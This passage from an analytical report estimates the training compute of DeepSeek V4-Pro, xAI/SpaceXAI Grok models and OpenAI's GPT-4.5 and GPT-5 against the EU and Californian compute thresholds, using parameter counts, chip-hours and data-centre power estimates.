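in the forward pass, because the model first compares the token with the item and then adds in the item's content. Each of those steps takes a multiplication and an addition per number. The backward pass takes twice as many operations again. Over 61 layers and 33 trillion tokens, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP for each item that a token attends to in a layer. V4-Pro would therefore reach the threshold if its tokens attended to about 190 items per layer on average.

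In every layer, a token attends to the 128 most recent tokens, which accounts for about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and to earlier text in compressed form. About half the layers merge every four earlier tokens into one item and select at most 1,024 items. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one item and use all the items. With 500 earlier tokens available, a token attends to an average of about 190 items per layer, including the 128 recent tokens, which is almost exactly enough to bring V4-Pro across the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With 2,000 earlier tokens, the average is about 390 items, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. V4-Pro's total would then be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, with a correction of about 6%, as for Llama 3.1 405B.

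We don't know how far into a document the typical token is, because DeepSeek has not published the distribution of document lengths. DeepSeek began training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and extended them in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and a million. But it packed several documents into each sequence and prevented tokens from attending across documents, so a long sequence may contain only short texts. If every document were 1,000 tokens long, the average token would have about 500 before it. Papers, books and code files are often much longer, and DeepSeek put particular emphasis on collecting long documents. Attention alone is therefore probably enough to take V4-Pro's pre-training over 10^25.

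DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro to predict two tokens ahead as well as one, a technique called multi-token prediction. This requires an extra block similar to one of the model's 61 layers, which adds about a sixtieth to the total, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The second prediction also needs its own pass through the output layer, whose roughly 930 million parameters add another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, these add slightly more than the missing 3 × 10^23 FLOP, unless DeepSeek's figure of 49 billion active parameters already includes the extra work.

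Updating the parameters also takes computation. DeepSeek used an algorithm called Muon, which puts each matrix of parameters through ten rounds of matrix multiplication at every training step. Unlike the forward pass, this involves all the experts. V4-Pro's largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens, so the run must have taken at least 350,000 steps. Over that many steps, updating the experts takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under 1% of the total. When training became unstable, DeepSeek also went back a short way and did an extra forward pass over the data for a while, which it says added negligible overhead overall.

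The formula overstates the compute by 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP if DeepSeek's count of active parameters includes the table V4-Pro uses to turn each incoming token into numbers. The table has about 930 million entries, but looking up a token in it takes no multiplication. With this correction, attention alone could close the gap only if the average token had about 1,400 others before it in its document, up from about 500.

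### Post-training and the August version

*DeepSeek-V4* explains in detail how DeepSeek post-trained the model, but does not give the tokens or chip-hours used for post-training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks (in which a model uses software tools over many steps). Each specialist started from the same base model, learned from example answers and then went through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained different specialists to reason at different lengths. It then distilled more than ten specialists into a single model by having that model write its own answers and training its predictions to be closer to those of the specialists.

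These stages can use a lot of compute with little new data. In reinforcement learning, generating text takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, and training on it takes another 6. At 8 operations, V4-Pro would use 3 × 10^23 FLOP after about 760 billion tokens, or 2.3% of the number used in pre-training. In distillation, a teacher must also process the text, which adds 2 operations per parameter and lowers the number of tokens needed to reach the same compute to about 610 billion.

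DeepSeek has not published anything that shows whether it reached these amounts. Its agent training was clearly large, since a single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of practice environments at once. V4-Pro would cross the threshold if its post-training used only 3.1% as much compute as its pre-training, far below the 20% of the total budget that Erben and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

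The total is harder to calculate because it is legally unclear whether the training of DeepSeek's specialists counts. The Commission lets developers leave out the training of larger teacher models but counts the training of models that are merged. The specialists resemble both. They act as teachers, but they come from the same base model as the student, and the distillation is meant to combine their abilities. Even if their training doesn't count, the final distillation stage still should.

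On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview with a finished version. The score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 12.8 to 62.7, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版来了！对打Fable 5* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* describes the August version as having the preview's structure plus a module that generates text faster. The listed size rose from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters, but the unchanged structure suggests that DeepSeek continued training the same base model rather than starting a new pre-training run. In that case, the EU would add the further compute to the existing total.

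In its August release notice, DeepSeek (2026) advertises "Major Agent upgrades" but does not say how much training they took. An improvement this large suggests substantial further reinforcement learning, but the number of training operations cannot be calculated from a test score. Better practice tasks, or better software around the model during the test, could account for part of the gain.

### Checking the formula against hardware

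Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the formula, because Meta published both the number of tokens and the chip time. The parameter-based estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the same figure on the same basis. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time. At 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives

(3.08 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about 15% higher than the parameter-based estimate. The two would agree if utilisation were 35%. Llama exceeds the European threshold on either estimate, since both are about four times the threshold. But a 15% error would matter for V4-Pro, because it would be five times the distance between that model's estimate and the threshold.

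Llama is also an easier case than most. If a hardware-based estimate for V4-Pro differed by 1.4 times, the average factor Erben and colleagues found across their 23 models, it would be either 6.9 × 10^24 or 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Since 1.4 is an average, the two estimates for some models must differ by more.

Under their proposal to use the geometric mean of the two estimates, V4-Pro would cross the threshold if the hardware-based estimate were above 1.03 × 10^25, 6% more than the parameter-based one. The factor of 1.4 does not show which side of the threshold is more likely, because a hardware-based estimate could be higher or lower. The omitted operations suggest that V4-Pro is more likely to be above the threshold, because counting nearly any of them would raise the total.

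Outsiders cannot currently make the hardware estimate, because DeepSeek's account of V4's pre-training does not give the number of chips or the length of the run. It also doesn't make clear which chips were used. DeepSeek tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, which have different peak speeds. Even a published number of chip-hours would probably not settle the question. At about 40% utilisation, an error of one percentage point in that figure changes the result by 2.5%, nearly the whole margin. A full count of operations from DeepSeek would be much more useful.

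### Other open models

The same arithmetic gives clearer answers for most other models with published parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Share of the European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | About 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 180% |
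| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

The estimate for Nemotron comes from Epoch AI. Nemotron and Llama are dense models from 2024, and both are well above the threshold even though they were trained on far fewer tokens than DeepSeek's recent models.

Some Chinese models that are not open are also close to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of GLM-4, from the company now called Z.ai, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that of Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25. Both estimates rely mainly on parameter and token counts. They are above the threshold, unlike V4-Pro's, and counting the omitted operations would mostly raise them. If the parameter and token counts are right, an estimate slightly over the threshold is therefore less likely to put a model on the wrong side than one slightly under it.

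V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, has two published figures for active parameters, 8 billion for reading a prompt and 16 billion for writing an answer. The prompt figure is lower because most prompt tokens skip the second half of the network. In pre-training, the model has to predict what follows at nearly every position, so the text passes through both halves, and 16 billion is the right figure for estimating training compute. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate to 2.2 × 10^24. The model also has 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory. These count toward its total size but add little to the compute, because the model uses only a few of them at a time.

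V4.1-Flash also illustrates the main objection to compute thresholds, that a model trained with less compute can be more capable. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that the new base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and scores 5% to 10% higher on DeepSeek's held-out tests. By the simple formula, pre-training V4.1-Flash took less than half as much compute. A regulator relying on compute alone would focus on V4-Pro and ignore its better replacement.

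### V4's legal status and the next model

DeepSeek has said little that would help classify V4-Pro. In its April announcement, DeepSeek (2026) gives the parameter counts and claims performance close to that of the best closed models. Neither that announcement nor the August notice mentions training compute or the EU AI Act. Outsiders have no Commission list to check for V4-Pro, and the AI Accountability Lab found no training-data summary from DeepSeek.

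DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the open-source MIT licence. If the model is over the threshold, DeepSeek would presumably lose the open-source exemption from documentation requirements and also have to submit a notification. V4-Pro came out after August 2025, so it does not get the extra time that older models have to comply.

DeepSeek might still have an honest reason not to notify. The simple formula gives 9.7 × 10^24, which is well within the Commission's 30% tolerance of a true total of 1.03 × 10^25. But DeepSeek knows its document lengths and the amount of post-training, so it could make a much better estimate than outsiders can. It would also have to add the training it did after April. Outsiders could make the strongest case by calculating all pre-training operations, including attention, and requesting the post-training figures.

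The question may soon matter more for V4-Pro's successor. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send requests for it to V4.1-Flash until a new model, V4.1-Pro, was ready. V4-Pro's parameters remain available for download, so anyone can still run it. DeepSeek had not listed a release of V4.1-Pro by mid-November. If it trains that model on the same 45 trillion tokens as V4.1-Flash, the model will cross the threshold with more than about 37 billion active parameters, since

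10^25 / (6 × 4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.7 × 10^10.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters. If V4.1-Pro has the same number, its training compute would reach 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before counting attention or post-training, so it would cross the 10^25 threshold regardless of the details that decide V4-Pro's case.

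## xAI's Grok models: counting from chips, days and power

xAI is now part of SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, often talks about the size of its data centres, but the company has published much less about the parameters and training data of its recent Grok models. Outsiders therefore estimate its training compute with the hardware formula. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its models' dimensions but says little about its computers.

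### Grok-2 and Grok-3

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26. It based both estimates on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk, and labels them "high-precision". Grok-3, from February 2025, is the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

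Anyone can roughly rebuild the Grok-3 figure from public inputs.

| Input | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 100,000 H100s | Company and executive statements |
| Chip time | About 200 million hours | Press reports |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | The usual range for language models |
| Pre-training compute relative to Grok-2 | 10 times | Musk |

The chip time comes from R&D World, a trade magazine. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak speed, it gives

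(2 × 10^8) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 60% of Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that figure at 16-bit speed would take 65% utilisation, which is above the usual range. If xAI trained mostly with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak speed is twice as high, 32% utilisation would be enough.

Musk's comparison with Grok-2 also points to the lower figure. He wrote that Grok-3's pre-training used ten times as much compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, which would put Grok-3 at 3.0 × 10^26. But R&D World reports that Musk also thought xAI's new supercomputer, Colossus, might be closer to fifteen times as powerful as the old one. Fifteen times Grok-2's compute is 4.5 × 10^26, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. However, the models' compute would differ by the same factor as the computers' power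 only if the two training runs were equally long and efficient. Any error in the Grok-2 estimate would also affect both results. That estimate corresponds to about 21 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 20,000 chips for 44 days.

None of this affects which thresholds Grok-3 crosses. Even at 20% utilisation, 200 million hours come to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, as do 100 million hours at 40%. The reported hours are plausible, since 100,000 chips would supply them in 83 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated history of the site in Memphis, Tennessee, puts the equivalent of 100,000 H100s there by early September 2024, more than five months before Grok-3's release.

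### Grok 4 and its successors

Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI started from Grok-3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that the company's statements are "often vague". At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, those hours come to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The usual range of utilisation gives 1.8 × 10^26 to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 8-bit training at 40% would give 7.0 × 10^26.

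Epoch AI also estimates that the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but it calculated this from the same chip-hours, so the figure isn't independent support. It multiplied the chip-hours by the H100's maximum of 700 watts, by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, then took three-quarters of the result because chips rarely draw full power. The calculation would be more useful in reverse, because someone with a meter reading for the run could estimate its compute without knowing the number of chips. On the same assumptions, an H100-hour takes about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, so a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 90 gigawatt-hours.

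Grok-3 and Grok 4 may share a base model. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese AI outlet 新智元, says that both are built on the same base and that the 6 trillion parameters Musk gave for Grok 5 would be double its size. If they do share a base, the European Commission would treat them as one model with a single running total of training compute.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), and several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing in early December. If these models were trained further from Grok 4's base, Grok 4's training compute counts toward their totals, and they are over both thresholds. But they could also come from new, smaller runs. Musk said in April 2026 that the company was training seven models at once, so a higher version number is weak evidence of a bigger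 run.

### From power to chips to operations

When a company does not announce its chips, analysts can start from how much power its data centres can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate this for large AI data centres. They find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, in which cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into cooling capacity. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computing equipment can draw, known as IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that a whole facility typically draws about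 1.3 times its IT power.

The number of chips follows from

chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

where the overhead covers processors, memory and networking. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI sets it at 1.74. Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of one chip gives the site's peak FLOP/s.

The first cluster at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, allows a check. SpaceX disclosed 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts in its S-1, the document it filed before going public. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the researchers take this as server power, and their usual 14% for other equipment brings the IT power to 239 megawatts. An analyst who knew only that figure, and assumed 1.2 kilowatts per chip, would get

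239,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 114,000 chips,

which is within 4% of the disclosed number. Each of these chips can do about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the cluster matches about 278,000 H100s.

The estimate also depends on identifying the chip correctly. The same 239 megawatts would power about 172,000 H100s, and the site would be only three-fifths as fast. Strictly, a GB200 is a package of two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single chips when they count GB200s. Mistaking packages for chips in an announcement, or the reverse, halves or doubles the estimate.

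Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications suggest that a site's cooling capacity could be twice or half what its cooling model predicts. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, they had tuned the model on those same cases, so its predictions for new sites may be less accurate. They initially mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which led to an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Some Amazon buildings have no cooling equipment visible from above.

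The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so a developer's absence from it proves little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's public method does not explain how to analyse the satellite images, which makes the results harder for others to check.

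### How early each signal appears

| Signal | Lead time | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | About three to six months before the chips work, sometimes only weeks | How many chips, but seldom for which model |
| Site purchase or construction | Four to eight months at the Colossus sites, one to 3.6 years for large sites generally | Location and possible size |
| Power and building permits | Often before construction, but sometimes after operation begins | Planned generators, turbines and buildings |
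| Generators on site | Four months at Colossus 1 | That the company is not waiting for the grid |
| Cooling equipment | About six weeks for the first cluster at Colossus 2 | How much computing the site can support |
| Grid connection | After operation began, for most of Colossus 1 | Lasting capacity |
| Announcements | Anything from years ahead to after the fact | Intentions, and sometimes exact numbers |

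The range of one to 3.6 years comes from Epoch AI's data, as reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). xAI has been much faster because it converts existing buildings and brings its own power. At Colossus 1, work on a former Electrolux factory began in late April 2024, and 100,000 chips were running by early September. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, the first mobile gas generators arrived four months before the site started up. In May 2025, when the site already had about 200,000 chips, it was drawing 150 megawatts from the grid and xAI had asked for another 150. An analyst who waited for the grid connection would have missed all of Grok-3's training.

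Permits can also come late. Epoch AI's sources for Colossus 1 include a gas-turbine permit dated July 2025, ten months after the first 100,000 chips.

xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. A satellite image from 8 September shows 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and the first cluster appears to have been ready by 19 October. The cooling equipment was the most reliable early sign, but it gave only six weeks' notice.

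For models still being planned, analysts have to rely on orders and plans. Morales (2026) reported in September, in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, that the additions would bring the company close to 1.44 million chips, with a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them. In November, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in *Elon Is Doing It Again* and thought SpaceX could reach its target of about 13 gigawatts in 2027. SpaceX is more careful in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report for investors, which lists future compute capacity and the supply of power and chips among the matters on which its statements may prove wrong.

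### Days to each threshold

The 100,000 H100s in the earlier 90-day example perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP per day at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed. Newer clusters reach both thresholds much sooner.

| Cluster | Days to 10^25, 16-bit | Days to 10^26, 16-bit | Days to 10^26, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 | 29 | 15 |
| First cluster at Colossus 2 (110,000 GB200s) | 1.1 | 11 | 5.3 |
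| All of Colossus 2 in June 2026 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The last row is more an upper limit than a forecast, because a single run across a whole site would be unlikely to sustain 40% utilization.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That was the lowest median estimate among the five large developers it covers, but a sixth of that capacity would still be enough to cross 10^26 in a month. Since companies of this size all have enough chips to cross a threshold, a monitor can use capacity only to estimate the most compute they could use and how soon they could use it. Whether a particular model crosses depends on how the company chose to use its chips.

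Computing capacity can still rule out smaller developers. A company with 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and four years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. If a monitor is confident that the company has no other chips, it can rule out a crossing of the Californian threshold without knowing anything about the model.

### Shared clusters, number formats and executives' claims

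The largest error in the hardware method usually comes from assuming that the developer used every chip to train one model. Developers also use chips to answer users' requests and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and sees the same pattern at other companies.

SpaceXAI also rents chips to competitors. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 in about June 2026 and shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes coding software. 新智元 puts Anthropic's agreements at about 325,000 chips. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, which would leave some 95,000 at Colossus 2. *SpaceX*, an investor's analysis by robonomics, derives the same number and also reports a deal with Google for 110,000 chips. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips in June. If Google's chips are there too, about 235,000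 remained for SpaceXAI and Cursor, a little over half. This split can also change during a training run, because either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice.

The number format is another source of error. Epoch AI measures data centres by their 8-bit peak because it believes most frontier developers now train in 8-bit formats. An analyst who applies that peak to a 16-bit run doubles the estimate. Applying the 16-bit peak to an 8-bit run gives an underestimate, but usually by less than half, because 8-bit training rarely doubles the real speed. Moving data between chips does not get proportionally faster, so utilisation tends to fall.

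Musk often announces milestones before xAI reaches them. In January 2026 he said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. His claim assumed 550,000 chips, five times as many as were working at that point in Epoch AI's timeline. By mid-June the site had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, so the announcement was about five months early. An analyst who used the 550,000 figure to estimate the compute of a January training run would have overstated it fivefold.

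SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of "nameplate" compute capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), but it is unclear whether that figure includes cooling and power losses. Epoch AI's summer estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to 1.29 gigawatts of IT power, or about 1.7 gigawatts for the whole facilities. If SpaceX included cooling and power losses, the figures match. If it counted only computing equipment, it had about a third more capacity than Epoch AI estimated for June, perhaps because it had added chips since.

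### Grok 5

SpaceXAI planned to launch its next announced model, Grok 5, at the end of 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026, but missed both dates. The S-1, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted in May, describes the model as "currently being trained" at Colossus 2. This is better evidence than a post by Musk, because a company can face legal action over false statements to investors. In November, Musk suggested that the model might need another two or three months.

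The number of months since spring is a poor guide to the length of the run. In August, Musk still spoke of plans to add 25 years of SpaceX's data to the training, and in December he said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the training software. SpaceXAI may have paused the run or restarted it, and an abandoned attempt might not count towards the legal total.

The scenarios below instead use plausible lengths for a single training run. In April, when Musk said training was under way, Colossus 2 had two clusters of 110,000 processors each. Grok 5 trains on one of them in the middle scenario and on both in the high scenario.

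| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 110,000 | 220,000 |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^27 |

The range spans a factor of 35, and all of it lies above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even in the low scenario, which combines four pessimistic assumptions, the run would have to be shorter than 46 days to stay under that threshold. The high scenario is closer to an upper limit, given how many chips SpaceXAI has rented out. R&D World reported rumours that Grok 5 is training on more than 200,000 chips, which would favour the upper half of the range.

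Extrapolating the general growth trend gives an even higher estimate. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok-3, a model released two years later would take about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. All of Colossus 2, as it stood in June, would need five months at 40% utilisation to supply that. Other companies use part of the site, so the trend is a poor guide to this model.

The announced parameter counts are weaker evidence that Grok 5 will cross California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Musk has mentioned models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters without saying which will become Grok 5 or how many parameters are active. If the smaller model activated 3% of its parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro did, pre-training would take only 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP with that much data, it would need about 505 billion active parameters, or 8% of the total.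 Such a small run is unlikely because xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP with a base model half the size, but SpaceXAI has not published the figures that would rule it out.

Training would clearly cross the European threshold by either method. In the middle scenario, it would pass 10^25 in about 17 hours and 10^26 in a week. If SpaceXAI intends to offer Grok 5 in the EU, and the run it described to investors in May was the one that will produce the model, it probably had to notify the Commission before the summer.

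## OpenAI from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6: when a newer model is not a bigger run

OpenAI does not publish the parameter counts of its main models, but for several years their names were a rough guide to training compute. Each increase of one in the GPT number meant about 100 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and "plausibly" 10^25 for GPT-4, which fits the pattern.

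A leak supports the GPT-4 figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis by SemiAnalysis, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days and a utilisation of one-third, the hardware formula gives

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 × 8,208,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

Under the hundredfold rule, GPT-5 would have needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fortieth of the forecast. Epoch AI thinks the total was probably under 10^26 FLOP and very likely lower than for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. No earlier GPT model had used less training compute than its predecessor.

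OpenAI's chip supply was a reason to doubt the forecast. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, a 90-day run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP needs about 650,000 H100s. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. If the rule held, GPT-5 could not come out that summer, but OpenAI gave the name to a different kind of model.

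### More improvement from a smaller base

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. When post-training uses only 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it adds about 2% to the total, while tripling pre-training adds nearly 200%.

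In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold cut is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test used to measure performance.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Reasoning training involves a lot of trial and error, and each practice attempt takes more compute on a larger model. It also needs suitable tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and You believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than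 Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. People had also expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023, and GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at it.

All of this concerns only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The European rules let developers leave most exploratory experiments out of the count. A monitor who used the research budget as a guide would therefore have wrongly concluded that the compute counted under those rules rose from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

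The compute saving was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling it from there would double total training compute. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

Post-training has become the hardest part of a model's total training compute to estimate. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training for the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, took between 1% and 30% as much compute as their base models. For GPT-5, its range is 10% to 200% of pre-training. If GPT-5's pre-training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 4.4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. That entire range is above the European threshold, but it could fall above or below the Californian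 one.

### Capability as a guide to compute

Neither a model's name nor its performance reliably indicates the size of its training run. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, without a bigger run.

Across the industry, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The trend for the largest runs was fivefold growth a year, which would have meant a 56-fold increase over the same period. But the largest runs did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's example is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was larger than most of its competitors but did not clearly beat the best of them.

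Some entries in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP rest on this kind of inference. Epoch AI included GPT-4.1 because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time of its release. GPT-4.1 may well belong on the list, since OpenAI could easily exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. But the same reasoning would have put GPT-5's training compute above GPT-4.5's, contrary to what Epoch AI later concluded.

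### GPT-4.5 and the 10^26 line

Epoch AI has published two sets of figures for GPT-4.5 that fall on different sides of California's threshold. Its list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its breakdown of OpenAI's spending gives no total in FLOP, but it gives 10th and 90th percentiles for the inputs needed to calculate one.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
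| Chip time | 86 million hours | 396 million hours |
| Training compute at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation that would give exactly 10^26 | 33% | 7% |
| Utilisation that would give 6.4 × 10^25 | 21% | 4.5% |

The last two rows show that the figures are hard to reconcile. To get 6.4 × 10^25, OpenAI would have had to use the smallest plausible cluster for the shortest plausible time, at about the lowest utilisation typical for language models.

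Both inputs are unlikely to have been at the same extreme. If the two are independent and each is spread evenly around its middle on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate at 40% utilisation is 2.6 × 10^26, with an 80% range from 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26. That range does not include uncertainty about utilisation. In the central case, utilisation would have to be about 15% for the total to fall to 10^26.

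An estimate based on cost is similar, although not fully independent. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than the roughly $500 million for Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour, a $400 million budget would buy 200 million hours, or 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Under the same assumptions, a run of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost only about $90 million.

The hardware inputs deserve more weight. Epoch AI writes that it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and the length of its run than about its training compute. The evidence on the cluster includes satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 is labelled "low-precision" and is one of several estimates that Epoch AI inferred from test scores. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. The method also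 probably underestimates GPT-4.5's training compute, because the model performed worse than expected for its size.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one place. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". Training across several sites tends to be less efficient, which would lower utilisation, but it also means that the chips in Arizona may not have been all the chips OpenAI used. The number format is also unknown, and 8-bit training would raise the compute total.

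GPT-4.5 was therefore probably over 10^26 FLOP, but the list puts it well below that, and Epoch AI names Grok-3 as the first model in its dataset above that threshold. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, the same month xAI got its first 100,000 chips running in Memphis. OpenAI may well have completed a run above 10^26 FLOP before xAI did, even though both models came out in February 2025. The list dates from mid-2025, so its figure for GPT-4.5 is worth checking against the model's current entry in Epoch AI's database before using it.

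The discrepancy makes no difference in Europe, where both figures are more than six times the threshold. It also had no legal consequences in California when OpenAI released the model, because SB 53 came into force almost a year later. It matters more for forecasts, because a growth curve for OpenAI that starts at 6.4 × 10^25 will be about four times too low if the true figure is 2.6 × 10^26.

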